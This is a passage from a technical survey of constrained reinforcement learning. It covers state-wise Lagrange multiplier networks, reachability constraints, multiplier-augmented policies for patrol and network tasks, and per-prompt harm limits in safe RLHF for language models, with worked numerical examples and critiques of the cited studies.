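FAC did earn the highest return on three other tasks, in which simulated robots walk under a speed limit of 1.5. On the four-legged Ant, for example, it earned 2,121 at an average speed of 1.48, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 2,017 at 1.52. The theorem cannot explain this difference. A likely reason is that SAC learns more efficiently.

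### Warnings before the harm occurs

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the cost critic has less to learn from as the policy improves. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to FAC, that a policy that never makes a mistake receives no costs, so it loses its information about danger and starts making mistakes again. They conclude that FAC's limit on summed cost still cannot bring violations to zero.

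Their solution keeps the multiplier network and replaces the cost with a safety index that rises before a collision:

φ(s) = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ.

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, ḋ is how fast that distance is growing, d_min is the smallest acceptable distance, and σ, n and k are settings. With σ = 0, n = k = 1 and d_min = 5, a car standing 12 m away has an index of −7, which is safe. A car at the same distance but approaching at 10 m/s has an index of 3. At each step the index must fall if it is positive and must not become positive if it is negative.

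The trained policies had no violations in the follow-up's tests, which included a real vehicle controller connected to a simulator. However, the designer has to know which quantities predict danger. The guarantee also assumes that from every starting state some action keeps the index under control.

Fischer, Steiner and colleagues applied both ideas to simulated motorway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, which went online in December 2025 but dates from a 2023 conference. They used PPO to train a policy with a safety index and a state-dependent multiplier. The policy's planned path then served as the starting point for a conventional planner, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of driving. They ran each method for 1,000 episodes and counted how many ended with the car colliding or leaving the road.

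| Traffic | Learned policy alone | Conventional planner alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.8% | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| Dense | 54.0% | 78.8% | 35.3% |

The combination was safest, but it failed in about one in five episodes even in light traffic. In training, the learned policy failed less than half as often as PPO with no safety limit. Fischer and colleagues did not test a single multiplier with the same safety index, so the improvement could have come from the index alone.

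They also capped the credit for a very safe step at 0.1 to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. The cap also helps by limiting how much safe steps can make up for violations in the same run, since it takes about ten very safe steps to offset a violation of size 1.

### Limiting the worst future violation

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL) drops the sum over time. Let h(s) measure how far a state is on the wrong side of a safety boundary, with negative values on the safe side. The constraint applies to the worst value the run will ever reach:

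V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t), which must be at most zero.

A discounted sum gives little weight to a distant violation. Two of the studies below allow a discounted cost of up to 0.1. At γ = 0.99, a single unsafe step 230 steps ahead has a discounted cost just under 0.1, so a policy that causes it still satisfies the constraint. By contrast, V_h is positive however far ahead the violation is.

V_h can be learned one step at a time, as ordinary values can, because the worst violation from now on is either the current one or the worst from the next state on:

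V_h(s) = max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

This holds exactly when the next state is not random. A critic trained on this equation replaces FAC's cost critic, and the rest of the algorithm is almost unchanged. Policy training weighs reward against λ(s)V_h(s), and λ(s) rises wherever V_h(s) is positive.

The convergence proof requires a discounted version of the equation, which brings back part of the original problem. The training target becomes (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)), which mixes in the current safety margin. Suppose h is −1 at every step until a violation of size 1 occurs k steps later. The learned value is then −1 + 2γᵏ, which for γ = 0.99 is negative when the violation is 69 or more steps away. With γ closer to 1, the value stays positive for more distant violations.

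The largest feasible set contains every state from which some policy can keep h at or below zero forever. In a simple test system, position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5, and acceleration is at most 0.5 in either direction. Braking from velocity v takes a distance of v²/(2 · 0.5) = v². At position 0, with 5 units available, a velocity of 2 is therefore feasible because stopping takes 4 units, but a velocity of 2.3 is infeasible because stopping takes 5.29. The feasible set that RCRL learned closely matched one computed numerically from the equations of motion.

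Outside the feasible set, RCRL is designed to make the violation as small as possible. The designer doesn't know the set in advance, so the algorithm applies multipliers in every state and caps them at a large value. Where a violation is unavoidable, λ(s) rises to the cap, the reward hardly matters, and the policy minimizes the worst violation. In the braking example, the car brakes fully at 30 m even though it will crash. Inside the set, the multiplier is moderate, so the policy can still increase the reward. Earlier reachability-based methods often learned only the safest possible action in every state.

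The proof shows convergence to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the critics learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. The experiments used continuous states, so the proof does not cover them. In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes. RCRL learned to follow the permitted part of the circle without violations, while SAC-Lagrangian followed the whole circle more closely but broke the altitude limits. Both used SAC, so this comparison is fairer than FAC's. But they differed in both the constraint and the kind of multiplier, so the result does not show how much each contributed. RCRL also had more violations early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

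### Why multiplier networks oscillate

A single multiplier already oscillates because it lags behind the policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) in 2026, using a network to set a multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse in two ways. First, a high penalty at a hazard spreads to safe states nearby, because the network gives similar states similar multipliers. Second, once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, less of the recent data comes from there, so the network can forget a penalty that is still needed.

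Even a single update can move a multiplier in the wrong direction. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and w, and outputs λ = u + w in a corridor and λ = w in an open room. Costs are 2 over the limit in the corridor and 1 under it in the room. Dual ascent with step size η should raise the corridor's multiplier by 2η and lower the room's by η. But FAC takes a gradient step on the parameters, which adds 2η to u and η to w. The corridor's multiplier therefore rises by 3η, and the room's rises by η even though its cost is under the limit.

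ALaM computes the value each multiplier should have and then trains the network to output it. If F(s) is the amount by which the expected cost from s exceeds the limit, the target is

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where ρ is a penalty factor. In the corridor example, the network can fit both targets exactly by changing u and w in opposite directions. Each training step may still disturb the neighbouring states, but the resulting error pulls them back towards their own targets.

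The other change adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. The policy's current weight on cost then becomes max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), which is the same expression as the target. If λ(s) = 1 and ρ = 2, the weight is 2 when the cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, and it returns to 1 as soon as the violation disappears. So the penalty reacts immediately, like the proportional term in PID control, but separately in each state.

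Prompt B from the earlier example shows how much the quadratic penalty can help. A full answer has reward 6 and cost 4, the limit is 1.5, and the right multiplier is 1.5. With ordinary dual ascent, a step size of 1 and a start at λ = 1, the model always answers, so λ jumps to 3.5. The model then refuses while λ drops to 2 and then to 0.5, where it starts answering again. With the quadratic penalty and ρ = 1, the model answers half the time at λ = 1. Its average cost then exceeds the limit by 0.5, which raises the weight on cost to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so answering more often would gain nothing. The next multiplier is also 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. At that value the best answer rate is 37.5 percent, whereas without the penalty every answer rate would score the same.

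Zhang and colleagues start with a small ρ and multiply it by 1.01 whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. They update the multiplier network once every 200 policy updates, taking five small training steps each time.

They prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof relies on the convexity assumption that the two-gate example violates. It also assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly and that each policy update finds the true optimum. The theory therefore leaves out the sharing between states that causes the oscillation.

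The proof also assumes without proof that an optimal multiplier exists, which convexity alone does not ensure. The earlier dosing example, with benefit a and toxicity a², satisfies the stated assumptions if the dose is bounded, but no finite multiplier is optimal when the limit is zero. The theory uses a limit of zero, so with costs of 0 or 1, F(s) is never negative and the multipliers can only rise. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 to avoid too much caution, which also lets the multipliers fall.

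### How well ALaM works

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and four million steps per run. They also reran FAC on the same SAC base as the single-multiplier method, which fixes the main problem with FAC's original comparison. FAC and the single-multiplier method both oscillated strongly. In the harder button-pressing tasks, the single multiplier led to severe violations, while FAC became so conservative that its performance suffered. ALaM was stable and had the best overall combination of return and cost. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian method adapted from APPO reduced the oscillation but often lowered return.

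The overall scores are normalised so that the worst method on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can make a small difference look large. Shengbo Eben Li co-wrote both this paper and FAC, so the criticism of FAC does not come from a rival group.

In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network by ordinary dual ascent. This version oscillated more and had lower returns and more violations, so fitting the targets provides a benefit beyond that of the penalty. They did not test fitted targets without the quadratic penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unclear.

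When mapped across states, the learned multipliers appear to track physical risk. As a robot moves faster, its multipliers rise around an obstacle, because it needs more room to brake, and fall inside the obstacle, because it leaves sooner and so takes fewer unsafe steps. FAC's network instead gave nearly uniform high values at high speed. These maps are a better test than FAC's two episodes because they cover many states, including speeds the robot rarely reached in training. However, Zhang and colleagues judged the maps by eye on two tasks.

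### Independent comparisons

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared FAC against a single-multiplier method on six tasks with five seeds each. Both methods used TD3 as the base algorithm.

| Task | Return, single λ | Return, FAC | Unsafe steps, single λ | Unsafe steps, FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 897 | 979 | 27.2% | 1.1% |
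| Pole balancing | 232 | 214 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Quadrotor path | 241 | 218 | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Navigation | 12.3 | 9.7 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Robot arm | 0.77 | 0.92 | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Driving | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

FAC's final policy had fewer unsafe steps on five of the six tasks, though the difference on pole balancing was negligible. Its return was lower on four. Over all of training, FAC was safer on all six. The single multiplier's unsafe rate on the robot arm may be a copying error, because it matches an unrelated method's in both the mean and the confidence interval.

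Both multiplier methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, especially FAC. The same study suggests that the multiplier network may be unnecessary. Its own method, USL, penalises only the part of each state's expected cost that exceeds the limit, using a fixed weight of 5 in every state. If that weight is at least as large as every optimal λ(s), the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. The penalty can still differ between states because it is zero wherever the expected cost is below the limit.

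USL also corrects each action before the robot takes it. With the fixed penalty alone, 5.1 percent of steps were unsafe on the speed-limit task, more than with FAC, but only 0.5 percent were unsafe on the quadrotor path, where the return was also higher. A fixed penalty does not identify states where the constraint cannot be satisfied, and it fails where the required multiplier is larger than the chosen weight.

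Results with TRPO as the base algorithm also favour FAC. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) tests it on a navigation task with 1, 4 or 8 pillars. FAC reduced cost by 14, 41 and 43 percent respectively compared with TRPO-Lagrangian, with nearly the same reward each time. With 4 pillars, it had the lowest cost of all twelve methods tested, including the paper's own.

This makes it hard to accept, at least as a general statement, the claim by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, that FAC "performs poorly in practice". Their objection that FAC relies on strong assumptions is better founded. Their own method avoids a multiplier for every state by limiting the expected maximum cost in a run. The agent keeps track of the highest cost so far, and the method counts only the amount by which each step exceeds it. For costs of 1,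 3, 2 and 5, the amounts counted are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5, so a standard method for limiting total cost can limit the maximum. But the limit applies to an average over runs, so a run with a low maximum can still offset one with a high maximum.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also uses TRPO for both kinds of multiplier in its benchmark and found mixed results across robots and tasks. However, the comparison may not test state-wise limits, because in the printed formula for FAC, λ(s) multiplies the amount by which the policy's overall expected cost exceeds the limit, which is the same number in every state. Taken literally, the formula imposes a global limit whose single multiplier is the average of λ(s). The benchmark's code may differ from the formula, so it is worth checking before using the results as evidence about state-wise limits.

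### Adding context to a single multiplier

Giving an ordinary multiplier information about danger might provide some of the benefit of a multiplier network. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried this in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. During training in driving simulators, CLIP compared images with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier. They used the average score, along with the usual cost, to update a single multiplier.

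The danger score had a negligible effect on the multiplier λ. In the main runs on a racing track, the score averaged 0.624 against a reference level of 0.5, and the update multiplied the difference by 0.01. This added about 0.001 to a cost violation that was typically around 15. Across 189 runs, removing the score would have changed λ by at most 0.00036.

The main problem was that each update averaged the danger score over 20,000 steps, which removed any information about when or where the danger occurred. A larger coefficient would not have fixed this, and even a perfect detector would only have tightened or loosened the average limit. CLIP was also far from perfect, since its danger scores did not rise before collisions on the racing track.

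In the densest traffic, the share of episodes with very high costs fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent, but the multiplier cannot have caused this. Tetteh and Fleming had also added a reward for images that looked safe, and some of the improvement may come from cars driving less. The experiment does not test state-wise multipliers, because at any moment λ was the same in every state.

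## Why feed the multiplier to the policy as an input?

Even when the limits apply only to long-run averages, knowing the right multipliers may not be enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple patrol task. They solve the problem by giving the policy the current multipliers as an input and continuing to update them while the agent works.

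### The monitoring problem

An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base, it must go to one of the sites on the next step. From a site, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and, while meeting that requirement, as much time as possible at the base.

The best policy chooses each of the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time at each location. It cannot spend more time at the base because the two requirements take up the other two thirds.

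These requirements set a minimum, so the multipliers act as bonuses instead of charges. The agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at site 1 and λ₂ for each step at site 2. (The Lagrangian also subtracts a third of λ₁ + λ₂ at every step, which is the same for all policies.)

| Weights | Best behaviour for those weights | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ differ | spend no time at the site with the lower weight | that site needs a third of the time |
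| equal, below 1 | be at the base every other step | the sites share half of the time but need two thirds |
| equal, above 1 | stay at a site forever | the base gets no time |
| both equal to 1 | anything | all policies score the same |

If both weights are 2, the agent could toss a coin at the start of each run to decide which site to stay at. Each site would then get half the time on average across runs, but every run would neglect one site.

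With both weights at 1, the agent earns 1 at every step, wherever it is. The optimal policy gets the highest possible score, but so does a policy that never leaves site 1. The reward therefore doesn't favor either policy during learning.

### The right value without the right policy

Strong duality still holds. At λ = (1, 1), the highest average score is 1, and subtracting the constant 2/3 leaves 1/3, the share of time the best policy spends at the base. Other multipliers give looser upper bounds, such as 0.42 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.67 at (2, 2). Solving the dual problem therefore gives the optimal value and multipliers, but not the policy.

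Every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, it must be the solution, but ties are common. Constrained problems often require a random policy, while a Markov decision process without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the solution must be random, some deterministic policy therefore also maximises the Lagrangian. The tie at λ = 1.5 in the three-prompt example left only the probability of answering B open, whereas the tie here leaves the whole policy open.

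Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that some simple tasks cannot be specified without constraints. Their proof covers fixed weights on these three rewards. A bonus for visiting whichever site is further behind would also work, but it has to change over time. Multipliers that keep changing provide such a bonus.

### Train once, then keep updating

During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of a state s and multipliers λ. For each λ, the reward is the ordinary reward plus the bonuses weighted by λ. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn a single policy π(s, λ) that gives the best behaviour for each set of weights. The requirements don't affect the policy at this stage, because they only add a constant to the reward.

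During execution, the policy no longer learns. The multipliers start at zero, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch. The algorithm then updates each multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(share of the epoch spent at site i − 1/3)).

This is ordinary dual ascent, except that it runs while the agent works. If the agent neglects site 1, λ₁ rises until the policy sends the agent there.

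Suppose η = 0.5, the epochs are long enough for the moves between locations to be negligible, and the agent chooses the base when it is indifferent. After 19 updates, the multipliers enter a six-epoch cycle that starts at the third row below.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | What the agent does | Base | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.08 | stays at site 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.08 | 0.75 | stays at site 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
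| 0.75 | 0.92 | alternates between base and site 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.92 | 0.83 | alternates between base and site 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | alternates between base and site 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1.00 | 0.92 | alternates between base and site 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Over the six epochs, each location gets exactly a third of the time, which is optimal. No single row meets the requirements, so stopping the updates at any point would leave the agent with a policy that fails them.

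The multipliers work as a memory. Apart from the floor at zero, λᵢ is η times the total time by which site i has fallen behind, measured in epochs. With η = 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps, a multiplier of 1 means that the agent is 20 steps behind. The floor limits the credit for extra visits. If the agent spends far more time at site 1 than necessary, λ₁ stops at zero, and the rest of the surplus cannot offset a later shortfall.

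### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has three conditions. Some policy must meet every requirement with room to spare, no step may miss or exceed a requirement by more than B, and the average over each epoch must be an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. If the policy is also the best one for each λ, then:

- the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one;
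- the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum.

In the monitoring problem, a step at a site exceeds that site's requirement by 1 − 1/3, so B = 2/3. With η = 0.5, the possible loss is 0.11, a third of the optimal reward of 0.33. But the proof bounds the deviations from both requirements together, which raises the possible loss to about 0.14. This is a worst-case bound, and the cycle above loses no reward.

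A smaller η tightens the bound but makes the multipliers adapt more slowly. With η = 0.01, the possible loss falls to about 0.002, but the multipliers need more than 1,000 epochs to rise from zero to about 1, and until then both sites get too little time.

The guarantee on the requirements is also weak for short runs. With η = 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps, an agent that starts with both multipliers at zero spends only 25 percent of its first 60 steps at each site. It never has to make up this shortfall, but the effect on the average shrinks as the run gets longer. After N epochs, the average shortfall at a site is at most λᵢ/(ηN), where λᵢ is the current multiplier. In the cycle, that is at most 0.002 after 1,000 epochs.

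### Two experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the three-location problem for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps with η = 0.5. The agent alternated between always leaving site 1 and always staying there, switching as soon as λ₁ passed 1. Over the whole run, it spent a third of its time at site 1.

The comparison was with a primal-dual method, which takes one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update. That method also met the requirements on average, but its policy switched about 8,000 epochs after λ₁ passed 1, because it had to relearn what to do. Its multiplier step was 200 times smaller, which makes the difference in epochs look larger than it is. Still, a policy that takes λ as an input doesn't need to relearn when λ changes.

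The second experiment used a continuous 10-by-10 area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. After a million training iterations, the researchers ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers at every step with η = 0.01. Every run met all four requirements, and regions with stricter requirements had higher average multipliers. The task had no other objective, so the experiment did not measure how much reward the method gives up to meet the requirements.

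### The limit is still global

The multipliers in this method vary with the agent's history, but at any moment λ₁ has the same value in every state, unlike the output of a multiplier network. No state has its own limit, so safety compensation between states is still possible.

Sootla and colleagues, who developed Sauté RL, object that it is unclear whether the algorithm trains a policy that is safe with probability one. They also consider the multiplier a poor indicator of risk during an episode and track the remaining safety budget instead.

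The objection is correct about the policy, since every policy in the six-epoch cycle fails on its own. But the theorem is about the actions the agent takes while the multipliers keep changing. Sootla and colleagues also restate the theorem's conclusion as a probability-one claim about an expected value, which isn't random. The original claim is stronger because it covers the average over each infinite run.

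Sauté RL therefore limits the cost of each episode, while an agent with a multiplier can exceed its allowance for a while and make up for it later. Only a per-episode limit is useful for a plane that has to land safely.

### Averaging past policies

Another way to find a solution is to average the policies from all epochs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that actions drawn from this average have the same long-run properties as the original run, but whether this holds depends on how the policies are averaged.

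In the six-epoch cycle, the policy stays at site 1 in only one epoch out of six. If we average the action probabilities at each location over the epochs, the agent stays at a site with probability 1/6 and spends only 27 percent of its time at each site. As in the two-gate example, the mistake is to ignore how often the agent visits each location. Weighting each epoch by the time the agent spends at that location gives a staying probability of 1/2, which is optimal. The agent can also pick one of the six policies at random, follow it for a long epoch and then pick again.

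Averaging policies is harder with neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their policies and storing every past network is impractical.

### Training that settles on one policy

Other researchers change the training so that the final policy is close to optimal, a property called last-iterate convergence. To do this, they have to deal with both ties and cycling.

Regularisation removes the ties. Lu and Lin, for example, add a reward for randomness. In the monitoring problem at λ = (1, 1), all moves earn the same, so any such reward makes the agent choose its two moves with equal probability. This happens to be the exact solution here, but regularisation usually shifts the solution slightly.

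*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as language-model training usually does. In the paper's smallest example, a model may choose a rewarding but risky action at most 30 percent of the time. Without the penalty, every policy is equally good at λ = 1, but adding it gives each λ exactly one best policy. At the paper's settings, the model takes the risky action 54 percent of the time at λ = 0.95, 30 percent at λ = 1 and 14 percent at λ = 1.05.

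Cycling can continue even without ties. Li and colleagues explain this with a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients at the same time, they circle around it and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 64 percent over 100 updates.

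An optimistic method instead uses a prediction of the next gradient, such as 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current gradient. In the same game, this shrinks the distance by about 40 percent. For a multiplier, these predictions add up to the running sum of past violations (an integral term) plus the latest violation (a proportional term), so the method is a form of the PID control that Stooke and colleagues used.

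*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence for both approaches, with a faster rate for the optimistic one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence for a regularised method with any number of constraints, assuming the algorithm can compute each policy's value exactly. Li and colleagues combine the reference penalty with optimism. They prove fast convergence to the solution when the policy can be any distribution over responses, but only to a region around the solution when the policy is a neural network.

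In their two-action example, the plain method kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged. Both used step sizes of 0.6. A linear approximation around the solution suggests that the plain method would also converge with step sizes below about 0.24.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be helpful under a limit on average harm. The optimistic version scored higher than the plain method on both helpfulness and safety, but they had deliberately chosen large step sizes that make the plain method unstable. The experiment shows that the optimistic version can work with such step sizes, but not that it beats a well-tuned plain method.

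### Uses in power and communication networks

A policy that has settled can run without a multiplier, but then it cannot adjust if conditions change. Recent applications of multiplier inputs are mostly in networks, where conditions change often and a temporary shortfall is acceptable.

*Long-Horizon Wireless Link Scheduling with State-Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (Garcia Camargo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules wireless links that interfere with each other. Every customer needs a minimum average data rate, so the links have to take turns, much as the agent has to alternate between sites. *Opportunistic Routing in Wireless Communications via Learnable State-Augmented Policies* (2025) applies the same idea to routing.

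*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) tests fixed weights in a simulation where buildings with batteries must keep average grid use below 27 percent of peak demand without postponing their own demand forever. The researchers trained separate policies for 414 fixed pairs of weights, and only 7 pairs met both conditions. So fixed weights can work here, unlike in the monitoring problem, but they are hard to find.

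With multipliers as inputs, each type of building needed only one policy. Each building updated its own multiplier and averaged it with its neighbours' multipliers, and the method scaled to 1,000 buildings. Without this averaging, the buildings stayed under the grid limit only by postponing more and more demand.

The choice of multipliers during training also matters. Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, trained a policy to save energy by switching off mobile network cells, with a limit on the average share of users with poor service. They compared single policies with policies trained separately for limits of 3, 5 and 10 percent.

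| Multipliers used in training | Training runs out of 5 that could reach each service level | Energy savings compared with separate policies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 15 | 2, 4, 1 | +0.9, +0.5, −0.2 |
| 0.1 to 50 | 4, 4, 5 | −6.8, −8.5, −9.2 |
| chosen to spread service levels evenly | 5, 5, 5 | +0.1, −0.3, +0.2 |

With the narrow range, the policy often missed the required service levels. With the wide range, about half of the training covered service worse than any of the limits allowed. For the last row, the algorithm picked a service level at random and used a table, updated during training, to find the multiplier that produces it.

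Ko and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the average error over a finite period. After each simulated day, their method changes log λ by α times the relative error. If λ stays within its allowed range, the average error over N days is therefore the target times the total change in log λ, divided by αN. For example, if the target is 5 percent, α = 0.5 and λ grows tenfold over 30 days, the average share of users with poor service over those days is 5.8 percent.

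In the tests under fixed conditions, λ took 2 to 9 days to settle. Most reported averages cover only the last 15 of 30 days, so they exclude this period. A better starting value can shorten the settling time. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains a second network to predict near-optimal multipliers, so the updates do not have to start from zero.

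## What do per-prompt limits do for language models?

Many methods for limiting harm from language models build on Safe RLHF, which uses a global limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained two models instead. Annotators ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model r(x, y), and the harmlessness rankings and labels train a cost model c(x, y).

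The labels matter because rankings alone don't determine where the safe range ends. For example, adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves all the rankings unchanged. Training therefore also pushes costs above zero for responses labelled unsafe and below zero for those labelled safe.

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as an almost-sure limit, c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they instead limit the mean cost over all prompts and responses, with an adjustable offset that can make the limit stricter. They move directly from the almost-sure limit to this global one, without using a per-prompt limit in between.

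*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, spells out the update of the single multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ,

where J is a moving average of the excess cost and α is a step size. Working with ln λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes large multipliers move faster. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, one update takes λ from 1 to 1.22, or from 5 to 13.6.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. With a global λ, adding these prompts could also change the weight on cost for every other prompt.

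### The best model for a given weight

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. For a single prompt, the objective is

E_π[r − λc] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Define

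π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(x, λ),

where Z(x, λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z(x, λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π_λ. The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

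Suppose the reference model responds to a harmful request with an unsafe answer half the time and a refusal half the time. The unsafe answer has reward 4 and cost 10, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −5. With β = 1, the optimal model behaves as follows.

| λ | Probability of the unsafe answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 9.7 |
| 0.31 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0.0017% | −5.0 |

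No finite λ brings the probability of an unsafe answer to zero, because an exponential is always positive, so the trained model can still give any answer the reference model could. In this example the remaining probability is tiny at λ = 1, because the two costs differ by 15 and each unit of λ divides the odds of the unsafe answer by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Responses just over the limit are the hardest to suppress, since if the costs differed by only 0.02, each unit of λ would reduce the odds by about 2 percent.

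As λ grows without bound under the ordinary cost, the model ends up giving only the response with the lowest cost, however unhelpful it is. Under the rectified cost, the probability of unsafe responses falls to zero, while λ has no effect on the relative probabilities of safe ones. The model becomes the reference model restricted to safe responses and reweighted by exp(r/β). This is the optimum under an almost-sure limit, provided the reference model can give a safe response to every prompt.

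### A weight for each prompt

Under a per-prompt limit d on expected cost, the solution has the same form, with λ(x) in place of λ. By weak duality, β ln Z(x, λ) + λd is an upper bound on the best value achievable for prompt x. A global limit uses the single λ that minimises the average of these bounds over all prompts, whereas a per-prompt limit uses the λ(x) that minimises each bound separately. The average of the separate minima is at most the minimum of the average, and the difference is the value lost under the stricter limit.

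Suppose half of all prompts are harmful requests like the one above, and the rest are harmless prompts where every response has a cost of −5. With a global limit of 0, λ is 0.22 and the model gives the unsafe answer to two thirds of the harmful requests. The harmless prompts offset the harm. With a per-prompt limit of 0, λ(x) is 0.31 for harmful requests and 0 for the others, and the model gives the unsafe answer one third of the time. (In the earlier three-prompt example, adding this KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that answers half the time changes the per-prompt multipliers only slightly, from 0, 1.5 and 4 to 0, 1.63 and 4.)

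The per-prompt limit stops harmless prompts from offsetting harmful ones, but a refusal that the cost model scores at −5 can still offset an unsafe answer to the same prompt. When a cost model gives large negative scores, only a limit on each response completely rules out such safety compensation.

### Computing the weight before training

Dual ascent has to update the language model each time λ changes. The exact solution avoids these updates because Z(x, λ) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses. A designer can sample responses once, score them, and find λ from the scores without training anything.

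In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. The average bound is a convex function of λ, so standard methods find its minimum quickly. They then trained the language model once, with the chosen λ built into the reward. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning.

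Their limit requires the trained model to be safer on average than the reference model by a chosen margin. They tried eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the trained models came close to the predicted gains in safety. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their method offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the alternatives they tested, including Safe RLHF.

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, finds λ in the same way but never trains the language model. It samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called Best-of-N. For Llama-3.2-3B, it found λ = 0.6. With smaller values the mean cost exceeded the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness more than the limit required.

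Picking the best of N samples is not the same as sampling from π_λ, and the rule for picking does not involve β, although the paper treats the calculation as exact for Best-of-N. The good match at λ = 0.6 is therefore better read as an experimental result than as a consequence of the theory. For methods that steer the model token by token, the paper calls the calibrated λ a heuristic.

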